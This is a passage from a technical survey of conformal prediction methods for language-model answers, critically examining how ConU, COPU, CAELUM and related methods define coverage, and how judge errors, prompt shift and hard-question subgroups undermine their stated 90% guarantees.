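ConU scores an answer by how often its meaning recurs among the samples, so it works with models that return only text. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *ConU*, group the samples by meaning and give answer y the uncertainty

U(y) = 1 − ½ · F(y) − ½ · (1/K) · Σ S(y, y_k) · F(y_k).

Here F is the share of samples with the same meaning, K is the number of groups, and S is the similarity between y and a member of group k. The sum runs over all the groups. Suppose ten samples contain Paris six times, Lyon three times and Nice once, and any two different cities have a similarity of 0.4. Paris then has an uncertainty of 0.57, Lyon 0.75 and Nice 0.87.

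For each calibration question, ConU takes the samples that agree with the reference answer and records the uncertainty of the one most similar to that answer. The threshold is the usual conformal quantile of these values. With a threshold of 0.8, the set in the example would contain Paris and Lyon.

ConU leaves a question out of calibration if none of its sampled answers is correct, because there is nothing to record. It also assumes that every new question has a correct sample. The appendix's justification for this assumption doesn't hold, because the researchers removed the failures from the calibration set, so a new, unscreened question isn't exchangeable with the ones that remain. The argument in the appendix is that none of the N calibration questions failed, so by exchangeability a new question should fail with probability at most 1/(N + 1). If sampling fails on 200 of 1,000 questions,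 applying this argument to the other 800 puts the failure rate at no more than 0.12%, when it is really 20%.

In tests of seven models on four datasets with α = 0.1, coverage ranged from 90% to 100%, and the average set size ranged from 1.03 to 4.28 answers. Llama-2-7B covered 100% of questions from a medical exam, although its most likely answer was right on only 38% of them. That is plausible only if the test questions were also limited to those with a correct answer among the ten sampled. In that case, the 90% is a share of only the questions that the model can answer within ten tries. If it can answer 60% of all questions that way, covering 90% of those means covering 54% of the total.

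Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real use would require a way to verify that the samples include a correct answer, and *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* calls it unrealistic to assume that they do. Still, using the score to pick the least uncertain answer from each set was up to five percentage points more accurate than taking the model's most likely answer.

### COPU adds the reference answer

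*COPU* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) also objects to the assumption that the samples include a correct answer. If the reference answer is not among the samples, COPU adds it to the candidates. The model then takes the question followed by each candidate and returns the probability of each token in the candidate. COPU multiplies these probabilities, rescales the products with a softmax so that they add up to 1 across the candidates, and uses one minus the result as the nonconformity score.

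Coverage for Llama-2-7B on trivia questions stayed within about half a percentage point of every target from 68% to 75%. Six models on four datasets covered 87% to 97% of questions at a target of 90%, usually with only five samples per question. Conformal language modeling worked only for a limited range of targets.

COPU adds the reference answer to the sampled answers for test questions as well as calibration questions. This keeps the scores exchangeable, so the coverage theorem holds, but nobody can do this for a new question, which has no reference answer. In real use, the set would contain only sampled answers, so its coverage could not exceed the share of questions for which the model samples a correct one. If that share is 70%, a reported coverage of 90% would fall to at most 70%. The reported figure measures how often the threshold would keep the correct answer if it were always among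 the candidates.

The threshold would also be slightly off. If all the candidates have negligible probability, each scores about 0.83 when there are six, but removing the added reference leaves five, and each then scores 0.80.

The comparison with conformal language modeling is unfair because that method had to find its own answers. The ceiling limits that method's range but doesn't appear in COPU's figures. COPU can still measure a model's uncertainty on a benchmark with known answers, and Wang and colleagues mainly use its set sizes for this purpose.

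Hu and colleagues use the references in a more defensible way. They score the reference of every calibration question, whether or not the model produced it, and change nothing for new questions. This keeps every calibration question, but the proof must also assume that, among new questions with an admissible sample, the score of the best such sample is exchangeable with the reference scores from calibration. That assumption is doubtful, because a reference the model never produced will usually look more uncertain than an answer it did produce. The error is at least conservative, since higher calibration scores raise the threshold and enlarge the sets.

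### The lowest miss rate that sampling allows

In March 2026, Ye Li and co-authors proposed in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* to estimate the limit and tell the user which targets are out of reach. Their method has two stages:

1. Draw 20 answers to each of n calibration questions and count the questions with no admissible answer. The minimum risk level is this count divided by n + 1.
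2. If α is at least that high, give every answer a reliability score F between 0 and 1 and keep those with F ≥ 1 − λ. Conformal risk control chooses the smallest λ for which (misses + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

A question with no admissible sample counts as a miss at every λ, so calibration can use all the questions and the scores don't have to be defined for missing answers.

The stated minimum for α can be slightly lower than stage 2 requires. Suppose 100 of 500 calibration questions have no admissible answer. The stated minimum is 100/501, or 0.1996, so a user who chooses α = 0.2 should be safe. But even the set of all 20 samples misses on those 100 questions, so the rule in stage 2 requires 101/501, or 0.2016, to be at most α, and no λ satisfies it. The paper's derivation describes replacing the unknown loss of the new question with 1, but the printed formula omits that 1. Hu and colleagues, several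 of whom also worked on this paper, included it in their own bound two months later.

The gap left by the missing correction is always 1/(n + 1), or about 0.05 percentage points with the 2,000 calibration questions in the main experiments. Sampling error in the failure count is a bigger problem. With 100 failures in 500 questions, the estimated failure rate has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, about nine times the gap for 500 questions.

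The guarantee applies whenever α is above an estimated minimum, but that estimate may be too low by chance. Suppose that no sampled answer is correct for 22% of questions, and that a user with 500 calibration questions chooses α = 0.2. No set of samples can meet that target. Even so, about 13% of calibration sets would contain 99 or fewer such questions and pass the check in stage 2, and every threshold chosen from them would miss on at least 22% of new questions. Conformal language modeling and SAFER use a binomial test that limits these false passes to a share δ of calibration sets.

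### A score that ignores disagreement

The reliability score F combines three signals. The first is the model's probability for the answer, with more weight on the tokens that matter most to its meaning. The second is the answer's average similarity to the other samples. Li and colleagues standardize both within each question, add them with weights and squeeze the total into the range from 0 to 1. They then multiply it by the third signal, a power of

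(size of the answer's group) / (size of the largest group),

where a group contains all the samples with the same meaning. With a power of 1, an answer given five times gets half the weight of one given ten times.

This construction ranks the answers to one question sensibly but discards most of the information about how hard the question is. The ratio is 1 when all 20 samples agree, because every answer belongs to the largest group, and it is also 1 when all 20 differ, because every group has one member. Standardizing also removes the overall level of the other two signals, so total agreement and total disagreement can lead to similar scores.

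As expected after calibration, dropping parts of the score changed the set sizes much more than the coverage. Li and colleagues tested five models with three to 14 billion parameters on conversations, trivia, science, finance and two sets of medical questions, with 4,000 questions each. Averaged over 100 random splits, coverage usually fell short of the target when α was below the estimated minimum and matched or exceeded the target when α was above it. The pattern was the same at all three strictness levels of the admission rule, and calibrating on a tenth of the trivia questions instead of half made little difference.

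They also merged answers with a similarity above 0.9, which made the sets smaller. Because the merging happens after calibration, the guarantee doesn't cover the merged sets, and a merge could remove a set's only correct answer.

More samples lowered the minimum, but by less each time. The table gives Hu and colleagues' figures for the share of trivia questions on which Llama-3.1-8B produced no admissible sample, depending on how similar an answer must be to the reference.

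| Required similarity | 5 samples | 10 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| 0.6 | 4.9% | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| 0.7 | 13.5% | 10.1% | 7.6% |

With five samples, relaxing the admission rule's required similarity from 0.7 to 0.6 lowers the failure rate more than quadrupling the number of samples does. A very low failure rate may therefore be due more to a lenient rule than to a good model.

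### CAELUM at the ceiling

Ilia Azizi made the ceiling itself the main subject of *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, published in November 2026. The paper's method, CAELUM, returns groups of answers instead of single ones:

1. The model writes five clarifications of the question, which may restate it or resolve an ambiguity.
2. It gives ten answers to each clarification, 50 in all.
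3. A program groups the answers by meaning and sorts the groups from largest to smallest.
4. The set takes groups in this order, as long as the groups already taken hold no more than a certain share of the answers.

If three groups hold 50%, 30% and 20% of the answers and the permitted share is 60%, the set contains the first two groups. It includes the second because the first holds only 50%, and it leaves out the third because the first two together hold 80%.

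During calibration, a question's score is the combined share of the groups ranked ahead of the one that matches the reference, or 1 if no group matches. Azizi calls a question matchable if some group matches its reference. Coverage cannot exceed the share of matchable questions.

The table shows CAELUM's coverage at a 90% target for three models with four to nine billion parameters. OpenNQ contains real search queries, PopQA contains factual questions about people and things of varying fame, and the last two datasets include ambiguous questions or instructions.

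| Dataset | Qwen3-8B | Ministral-3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 81.1% | 81.1% | 67.8% |
| OpenNQ | 70.0% | 73.3% | 55.6% |
| PopQA | 53.3% | 48.7% | 37.3% |
| SimpleQA | 36.7% | 34.0% | 20.7% |
| AmbigQA | 66.7% | 73.3% | 63.3% |
| AmbigInst | 93.5% (ceiling 100%) | 85.9% (ceiling 88.0%) | 93.5% |

Coverage equals the ceiling in 16 of the 18 cases, and only two cases reach 90%. When more than a tenth of the calibration questions have no match, the 90% quantile falls among the maximal scores those questions receive. CAELUM's threshold then admits practically every group, but coverage still falls short of 90%.

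This also explains why the most elaborate part of the method achieves almost nothing. CAELUM adjusts the permitted share for each question by multiplying it by a weight,

w = 1 + A + λE.

A measures how much the answers differ between clarifications, and a high value suggests that the question is ambiguous. E measures how much they differ within one clarification, and a high value suggests that the model lacks the knowledge to answer. Calibration picks the λ that gives the smallest sets. Over four random splits, sets contained about 2.21 groups on average, whether or not the weight included E. Changing λ from 0 to 100 altered the set size for only 3.6% of test questions, because most sets already contained every group. The chosen λ also varied a lot between splits, so Azizi warns against using it to explain why a model is uncertain.

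### How the matching rule moves the ceiling

CAELUM's ceiling depends on the program that compares answers with references. The program accepts a fairly small overlap of words or a moderate similarity between embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text). We can see the effect by changing the embedding model while keeping Qwen3-8B's trivia answers the same. The ceiling over all 300 questions was 78% with the usual embedding model and 94% with a second one at the same cutoffs. A third gave all texts such similar embeddings that the program put every answer to a question in one group and matched every reference, so the ceiling and coverage were both 100%.

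Azizi also had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, re-examine 4,118 cases that the program had marked as unmatched. It found 168 matches, which raised the ceiling by at most five percentage points for any combination of model and dataset. A second Gemini model confirmed only 73 of them. This check could only find correct answers that the program had rejected, and nobody checked the answers it had accepted. One PopQA reference was just a flag emoji, which the program reduced to an empty string that matched every answer. Because the matching rule is so lenient, the true ceilings may well be lower than those in the table.

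### Predicting which questions have an answer

If a model can't answer some questions, a natural remedy is to promise coverage only for the others. Nobody can see whether a new question is matchable, so CAELUM has an optional step in which a classifier predicts it from the wording of the question, before the model generates anything. CAELUM then calibrates only on questions that the classifier selects. Let ρ be the share of selected questions that have no match after all. Then

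1 − α − ρ ≤ P(covered | selected) ≤ 1 − ρ.

The upper bound is the ceiling among the selected questions. For the lower bound, the usual ranking argument shows that a new selected question has a score at or below the threshold with probability at least 1 − α. The set then contains the matching group unless no such group exists, and this exception can reduce coverage by at most ρ.

Azizi measured ρ in a separate audit of five models, including Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, on the six datasets. The table gives the bounds implied by the average ρ values for α = 0.1.

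| Classifier's cutoff | Questions selected | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97% | 57% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 64% | 74% |
| 0.7 | 19% | 74% | 84% |

Even the strictest cutoff, which sets aside four out of five questions, doesn't bring 90% within reach.

In the main experiment, coverage averaged 74% in the selected group and 65% overall. The classifier separated somewhat easier questions from harder ones but didn't produce any additional correct answers, so the harder questions still have to be answered some other way. The comparison also leaves out the evaluations in which the classifier did little better than guessing. Because Azizi used the calibration questions to identify those evaluations, the theorem doesn't strictly apply to the remaining ones.

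Models of this size tend to fail on the same questions. The three models in the first CAELUM table agreed about 81% of the time on whether a question was matchable, but would have agreed just over 50% of the time if their failures were unrelated. Drawing some samples from a second small model may therefore help less than hoped. On PopQA, adding the popularity of each question's subject to a simple classifier's inputs improved its predictions considerably, which fits the idea that models lack obscure facts.

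### Warnings that count as coverage

CAELUM can also add an "abstain" label to a set, much like the "Everything Else" label in CPQ. The label counts as a success if the samples contain no match. Azizi calls coverage that includes these successes "augmented coverage", and, as in CPQ, this coverage has no ceiling.

Azizi compared four rules for adding the label on 29 model-dataset combinations, with 50 answers per question. AUROC in the table is the probability that a rule's signal ranks a random question without a match above a random question with one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

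| Rule | AUROC | Sets with the label | Label justified | Coverage counting the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAELUM's trained detector | 0.78 | 46% | 57% | 92% |
| Disagreement within clarifications | 0.70 | 51% | 48% | 92% |
| Good–Turing estimate | 0.55 | 88% | 37% | 99% |
| CPQ's calibration | none | 85% | 38% | 99% |

CAELUM's sets contained a matching answer for only 65% of questions, so warnings account for much of the 92% coverage. The Good–Turing rule has the highest coverage but is the least useful, because its warning label is right 37% of the time, hardly better than the roughly 35% expected from random warnings.

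The trained detector is clearly better, but it learned from labeled results for other combinations of model and dataset, which could include another model's answers to the same questions. When Azizi also removed all models of the same family from the training data, the AUROC fell only to 0.75, but the same questions could still appear through other families. The detector might perform worse on new questions. The test also used 50 answers for every question, so it didn't evaluate CPQ's policy for deciding when to draw another answer.

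### Three meanings of 90% coverage

The figures in this literature can be far apart. Suppose 700 of 1,000 prompts have an admissible sample, and selection keeps one for 630 of them. The method adds an "abstain" label to 400 sets, including 270 of the 300 sets for prompts without an admissible sample.

| What the guarantee covers | Successes | Coverage | Methods that use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 630 of 1,000 | 63% | Conformal language modeling, SCOPE-Gen, Li and colleagues |
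| Prompts whose samples contain an answer | 630 of 700 | 90% | ConU |
| All prompts, counting a justified label | 900 of 1,000 | 90% | CPQ, CAELUM with the label |

Under two of the three definitions, a paper can report 90% coverage when only 63% of users get an acceptable answer. ConU's 90% is of limited use to an individual user, who can't tell whether a new prompt is among the 700. The third figure at least comes with a visible warning. COPU's figure fits none of these rows because its sets can contain an answer the model never generated.

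Someone who uses only the sets without a label needs to know what share of them contain an admissible answer. In the example, 600 sets have no label, and 570 of those prompts have an admissible sample. If selection keeps one at the same 90% rate, 513 of the 600 sets, or 85.5%, contain an admissible answer. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) controls a similar figure for single answers, the error rate among the answers that the system gives. An abstention therefore can't count as a success, but a system could still meet the target by answering very few prompts.

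### More samples and larger models

Azizi tried several ways to raise the ceiling. In the 26 cases where it started below 90%, sampling 50 answers per question instead of five raised it by 3 to 14 percentage points, with most of the gain coming from the first additional answers. On PopQA, even 50 answers from Qwen3-32B matched only 57% of the references.

A larger model raised the ceiling more on TriviaQA than on SimpleQA. With 50 fresh answers per question from each model, the ceiling over all 2,104 questions rose from 61% for Qwen3-8B to 66% for Qwen3-32B. It rose from 77% to 84% on TriviaQA but only from 35.0% to 36.6% on SimpleQA. Passing doubtful questions from smaller models to Qwen3-32B rescued at most 1.3% of the PopQA questions on which the system would otherwise have abstained. These results suggest that the models don't know the missing facts, in which case asking again won't help.

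The ceiling may be higher for stronger models. In a small pilot, the newer Qwen3.5-35B-A3B matched 63% of SimpleQA references, compared with 37% for Qwen3-32B. The pilot had only 30 test questions per dataset, so the true figure could be from about 46% to 78%, but even the low end is a clear improvement. In the CPQ tests, 57% of GPT-4o's SimpleQA sets listed a right answer without "Everything Else", so its ceiling there must be at least 57%.

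The leading models of late 2026 are stronger still, and their ceilings on such questions are probably higher than any in this section. Letting a model search for evidence should raise the ceilings further. The same pilot also shows that a higher ceiling doesn't make the abstention label reliable. Averaged over three datasets, 69% of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's sets contained a match, and 98% either contained a match or carried the label. But 82% of the sets carried the label, and only 36% of those labels were justified.

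## What every one of these guarantees assumes

Every method described so far relies on a judge, which may be a program, a model or a person, to decide which answers are acceptable. The guarantees cover the answers that the judge accepts, whether or not those answers are right. For example, CAELUM reached 100% coverage on trivia questions when the program that compared answers with references used one lenient embedding model. The guarantees also assume that new prompts resemble the calibration prompts, and most hold only on average over prompts.

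### A judge that never accepts a bad answer

Some errors by the judge do no harm to the guarantee. Let A(y) be 1 if answer y really is good enough, and let Ā(y) be the judge's verdict during calibration. Quach and colleagues call a judge conservative if Ā(y) ≤ A(y) for every answer, so it may reject good answers but never accepts a bad one. The guarantee then also holds for A:

1. If a set contains an answer that the judge accepts, that answer really is good.
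2. A set with no good answer is therefore a miss by the judge's standard too, so the true miss rate can't exceed the judged one.
3. With probability at least 1 − δ, calibration keeps the judged miss rate at or below α, and the true miss rate is then at or below α as well.

The argument doesn't depend on how a method builds its sets, so it also works for SCOPE-Gen and GPS. But more draws are needed when the judge rejects good answers. Suppose 40% of draws are good but the judge rejects 42% of those, so it accepts only 23% of all draws. If the draws are independent, getting the miss rate down to 10% or less then takes nine draws instead of five.

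A lenient judge can break the guarantee even if it rarely makes a mistake. Suppose that for 20% of prompts none of the 20 samples is correct, so true coverage can't exceed 80%, and that the judge independently accepts each wrong answer with probability 5%. A prompt counts as a success if the judge accepts any of its samples, so each of these prompts has a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, chance of being counted as a success. Measured coverage can then reach 93%, and calibration can certify a 90% target that these samples can't meet. The effect is smaller if the judge tends to make the same mistake about similar answers. In general, if a share b of prompts get a set in which the judge accepts only wrong answers, the true miss rate can be as high as α + b.

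Random errors in the calibration labels can make a method too strict or too lenient. *IntroConformal* (2026) describes a method that removes doubtful claims from image descriptions. When the researchers flipped 15% of the calibration labels at random, the claims looked less reliable than they were, so calibration chose a stricter threshold. The true error rate fell from 5.4% to below 0.1%, against a limit of 10%, but the method abstained 77% of the time instead of 25%. For answer sets, random flips can loosen the threshold instead, because a single wrong answer marked correct makes a set with no correct answer count as a success.

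### How often automatic judges are wrong

*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) compared automatic graders with human verdicts. In its pilot, exact matching rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. A looser rule, which accepted any answer containing the reference answer, rejected 19 correct answers and accepted two wrong ones.

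They then tested more graders on 384 answers that five systems, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, gave to trivia questions and search queries. The table gives the average score for wrong answers, which should be 0, and how far the average score for correct answers fell short of 1. For a grader that only accepts or rejects, these are its two error rates.

| Grader | Credit for wrong answers | Credit withheld from correct answers |
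|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1.0% | 82.1% |
| Answer contains the reference | 5.8% | 28.4% |
| BEM, a trained comparison model | 39.5% | 15.3% |
| Language model, yes or no | 2.7% | 19.8% |
| FactForm | 7.3% | 8.2% |

FactForm is the researchers' own grader. It accepts answers that match a reference unless they contain a serious error, and it checks the rest against evidence found by searching Wikipedia for the question. It has the lowest average of the two error rates, but the yes-or-no judge is safer for calibration because it accepts fewer wrong answers. Even that judge would accept at least one of 20 wrong answers 42% of the time if its errors were independent.

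Strict labels can also lead to a poor choice of confidence score. In the pilot, Feng and colleagues used exact matching to choose how to adjust the models' stated confidence. Per 100 answers, a cutoff of 0.8 accepted 57 fewer correct answers with the adjusted scores than with the raw ones, and rejected only eight more wrong ones. On new questions, a similar comparison gave a smaller difference that could have been due to chance.

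On other tasks, judges both accept wrong answers and reject correct ones. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports a judge of legal answers that accepted about 3% of the wrong answers and rejected 15% of the correct ones. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), a judge of answers to Brazilian university entrance exams agreed with human graders 87% to 89.5% of the time, while two human graders agreed with each other 94.5% of the time. The judge's most common error was to accept answers that the humans rejected. GPT-5.4 was also lenient in *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), where it gave a student policy assistant 1.44 out of 2 for correctness, compared with 1.24 from human raters.

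More encouragingly, *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports that a model judge agreed with a human on 98% to 100% of answers to several kinds of factual question. Model judges seem fairly reliable when a short reference is enough to decide whether an answer is correct, and less so when grading longer answers. For the X-ray reports, the radiologists' verdicts were almost unrelated to the CheXbert scores, and CheXbert passed the draft that left out the left lung.

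One remedy is to calibrate the judge. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses human labels to set how confident a judge must be to give a verdict. If its confidence is too low, the judge searches the web, and if it is still too low after that, the judge passes the answer to a person. The error rate among the judge's own verdicts stays below a chosen limit with a chosen probability. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) uses few labels to combine several noisy judges into one calibrated probability, and can add a conformal set of verdicts. If this set contains both "correct" and "incorrect", a cautious user can reject the answer.

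Both methods limit errors per answer, but a set of 20 answers gives the judge 20 chances to be wrong. Experts can check coverage more directly by reviewing a random sample of the sets that the judge counted as successes. If 4% of those sets contain no good answer, judged coverage of 90% corresponds to true coverage of at least 86%. Checking 300 sets takes far less work than judging all 12,000 calibration answers.

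### When new prompts differ from the calibration prompts

If a hospital calibrates on routine X-rays and then uses the system in intensive care, the new prompts are no longer exchangeable with the calibration prompts. Their correct answers will probably have higher scores, so sets will miss more often than α allows. A binomial test has the same problem because it measures the miss rate on the routine X-rays.

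Coverage can fall far below the guaranteed level when the calibration and test questions come from different subjects. *SConU* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calibrated Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice psychology questions with a permitted miss rate of 28%. The miss rate exceeded this limit on most of the 13 other subjects and reached 83% in mathematics. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects, calibrating on one subject and testing on the other. Every model's coverage was well below the 90% target on some pairs, and several models missed the target on more than half.

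Changing the prompt's instructions after calibration can break the guarantee. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a threshold calibrated with a standard prompt was supposed to keep the error rate below 10%. The error rate was 20.3% when the prompt asked the model to reason step by step, and 7.8% when the prompt was worded more formally.

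The guarantees also assume that the model's settings stay the same between calibration and use. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) examines changes in temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, and in quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory. When the settings differed, average coverage on four datasets was between 82.7% and 90.1%, against a target of 90%. Under the worst mismatch, nearly every model fell below the target.

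Updating the model can do the same damage without lowering its accuracy. *Continual Calibration* (2026) reports that coverage can collapse before accuracy does when developers repeatedly fine-tune a model. It proposes keeping some calibration examples for each task and recomputing the threshold after every update. This takes little work for multiple-choice questions because the correct options stay the same, but with free text, the updated model generates new answers that someone has to judge.

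Conversations also break the assumption, because each prompt includes the earlier turns and a mistake in the second turn makes one in the third more likely. Quach and colleagues exclude such dialogue from their guarantee. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025), which translates instructions into logical formulas over several dependent steps, treats a whole sequence of prompts as one example. The steps within a sequence can then depend on each other as long as the sequences are independent. *Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2026) divides the tolerated miss rate among the turns, so a model can stop early without losing the overall guarantee. In a chat, the calibration conversations would also have to come from people who saw the sets, since the answers a person sees affect their next question.

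### Reweighting and screening

If only the mix of prompts has changed, weighting can restore much of the lost coverage. Lin and colleagues do it as follows:

1. Convert the calibration prompts and a batch of new prompts, which need no labels, into embeddings.
2. Train a classifier to tell the two groups apart.
3. Give each calibration prompt a weight that estimates how much more common prompts like it are in the new batch.
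4. Choose the smallest threshold q for which

(total weight of calibration prompts with scores up to q) / (total weight + largest weight) ≥ 1 − α.

With equal weights, the weighted threshold is the ordinary conformal threshold. Suppose 19 of 99 calibration prompts concern mathematics and have the 19 highest scores. With α = 0.1, the ordinary threshold is the 90th smallest score, which covers all 80 other prompts but only ten of the 19 in mathematics. In the new batch, mathematics is three times as common and everything else half as common, so the weights are 3 and 0.5. The calibration weights add up to 97, and a new mathematics prompt adds 3, so the threshold has to cover a weight of 90 out of 100. This takes all 80 other prompts, with a combined weight of 40, and 17 mathematics prompts, with a combined weight of 51. On the new mix, the ordinary threshold would cover about 72% of prompts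 and the weighted one about 94%.

In the experiments, weighting raised the median coverage of all 16 models and made severe shortfalls rarer, with modestly larger sets. Some shortfalls remained. The theorem guarantees coverage of 1 − α minus a term that depends on how much the scores differ between calibration prompts and new ones after weighting, and nobody can measure that difference without labels for the new prompts. Weighting also can't correct for a new model, whose scores differ even on the same prompts. Lin and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions and say free text would need new scores and new ways to evaluate the sets.

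*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors* (Ulmer, Zerva and Martins, 2024) applies weighting to generated text one token at a time. For each token, the method finds the 100 most similar contexts in the calibration data and gives closer ones more weight. In German–English translation with the smaller of two models, its sets covered 83% of the correct tokens using 17% of the vocabulary, while ordinary conformal sampling covered over 99% using 94%. The coverage bound subtracts a term that is hard to estimate, and the bound does not apply to whole answers.

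SConU screens out unusual prompts instead. It measures the model's uncertainty u about each prompt, based on how spread out its answers are, and computes

p = (1 + number of calibration prompts with uncertainty of at least u) / (n + 1).

If only two of 99 calibration prompts are at least as uncertain as the new one, the p-value is 0.03, which is below a cutoff of 0.05, so the system declines to answer. With this screening, the miss rate in mathematics fell from 83% to 15%, but the 15% excludes the questions the system declined to answer.

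Wang and colleagues claim too much when they describe the remaining miss rate as rigorously controlled, because a prompt can pass the test and still come from a different distribution. If a model repeats the same wrong answer, its uncertainty is low, so the prompt passes easily. Recalibrating on labeled prompts from the new source is therefore still the safest fix. A few hundred were enough in the tests with different prompt wordings.

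### 98% on easy prompts and 58% on hard ones

Even with a perfect judge and no change in the prompts, 90% coverage can hide a large difference between groups. Suppose that 1,000 prompts include 800 easy ones and 200 hard ones:

| Group | Prompts | Coverage | Successes | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 800 | 98% | 784 | 16 |
| Hard | 200 | 58% | 116 | 84 |
| All | 1,000 | 90% | 900 | 100 |

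The hard prompts, a fifth of the total, account for 84% of the misses. A specialist who asks only hard questions gets 58% coverage, even though the system's stated 90% coverage is correct across all prompts.

Ideally, each prompt would have its own guarantee. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) explains that no method can provide this exactly from finite data without strong assumptions. A particular prompt usually isn't in the calibration set, so the data can't show how often the method fails on it. The paper's method instead lets the threshold vary with chosen features of the prompt, much like the enhanced version of conformal factuality.

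Calibrating each group separately is simpler. The user sorts prompts into groups before seeing any answers, and each group gets its own threshold. In the example, the hard prompts would get longer sets and the easy ones shorter sets, so that both had about 90% coverage. This also protects against some kinds of shift. If hard prompts become more common but the mix of prompts within each group stays the same, coverage is still about 90%.

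*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) shows this problem in real categories of questions. When calibrated jointly on questions about inventions and landmarks, ordinary conformal factuality met its target overall but not within each category. A version that adapts to the prompt came close to the target both overall and within each category.

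Smaller groups leave less data for setting each threshold. For α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the binomial test allows 84 misses among 1,000 prompts (8.4%) but only 12 among 200 (6%). If 1,000 prompts are divided into 20 groups of 50, the test allows one miss per group, so many groups will probably fail calibration if each needs its own 95% assurance.

Grouping also can't raise a group's coverage above that group's ceiling, and this limit applied to the prompts CAELUM's classifier selected. It doesn't reveal differences within a group either. For example, coverage might be 30% for rare diseases in the hard group, and nobody can correct for that without knowing to look for it.

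### Do people decide better with sets?

A valid set is useful only if it helps the person who receives it. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested this in a preregistered randomized controlled trial. Some participants got conformal sets, which are longer when the model is less certain, and others got fixed-size sets with the same coverage guarantee. Participants with conformal sets were more accurate by a statistically significant margin. Since coverage was the same, the benefit presumably came from the varying length.

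The trial used classification tasks, where a set is a short list of labels. A set of radiology reports takes much longer to read, and differences between the reports can be easy to miss. In the study by Kontogeorgis and colleagues, radiologists judged whether generated reports were acceptable. Those judgments don't show whether a set of drafts would help radiologists write better reports.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way for a person to use a prediction set is underdefined. Suppose a doctor gets a set containing pneumonia, a collapsed lung and fluid around the lungs. The 90% guarantee doesn't give the probability of each diagnosis, so the doctor can't tell from the set alone which one to treat first. A doctor with information the model lacks, such as the patient's history, might use the set to narrow the options or have good reason to look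 outside it.

The number of answers in a set can also mislead readers when the answers are free text. When Wang and colleagues merged answers with the same meaning, the average set for Qwen2.5-3B on trivia questions shrank from 8.07 answers to 1.08. A reader might take eight answers as a sign of a hard question, but they were usually the same answer in different wordings.

A trial with free text could randomly assign radiologists to receive one draft, a fixed number of drafts or a calibrated set, and compare the errors in their final reports and the time they took. The fixed number should give the same coverage as the calibrated set, as in the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, so that any difference between those two groups comes from varying the number of drafts.
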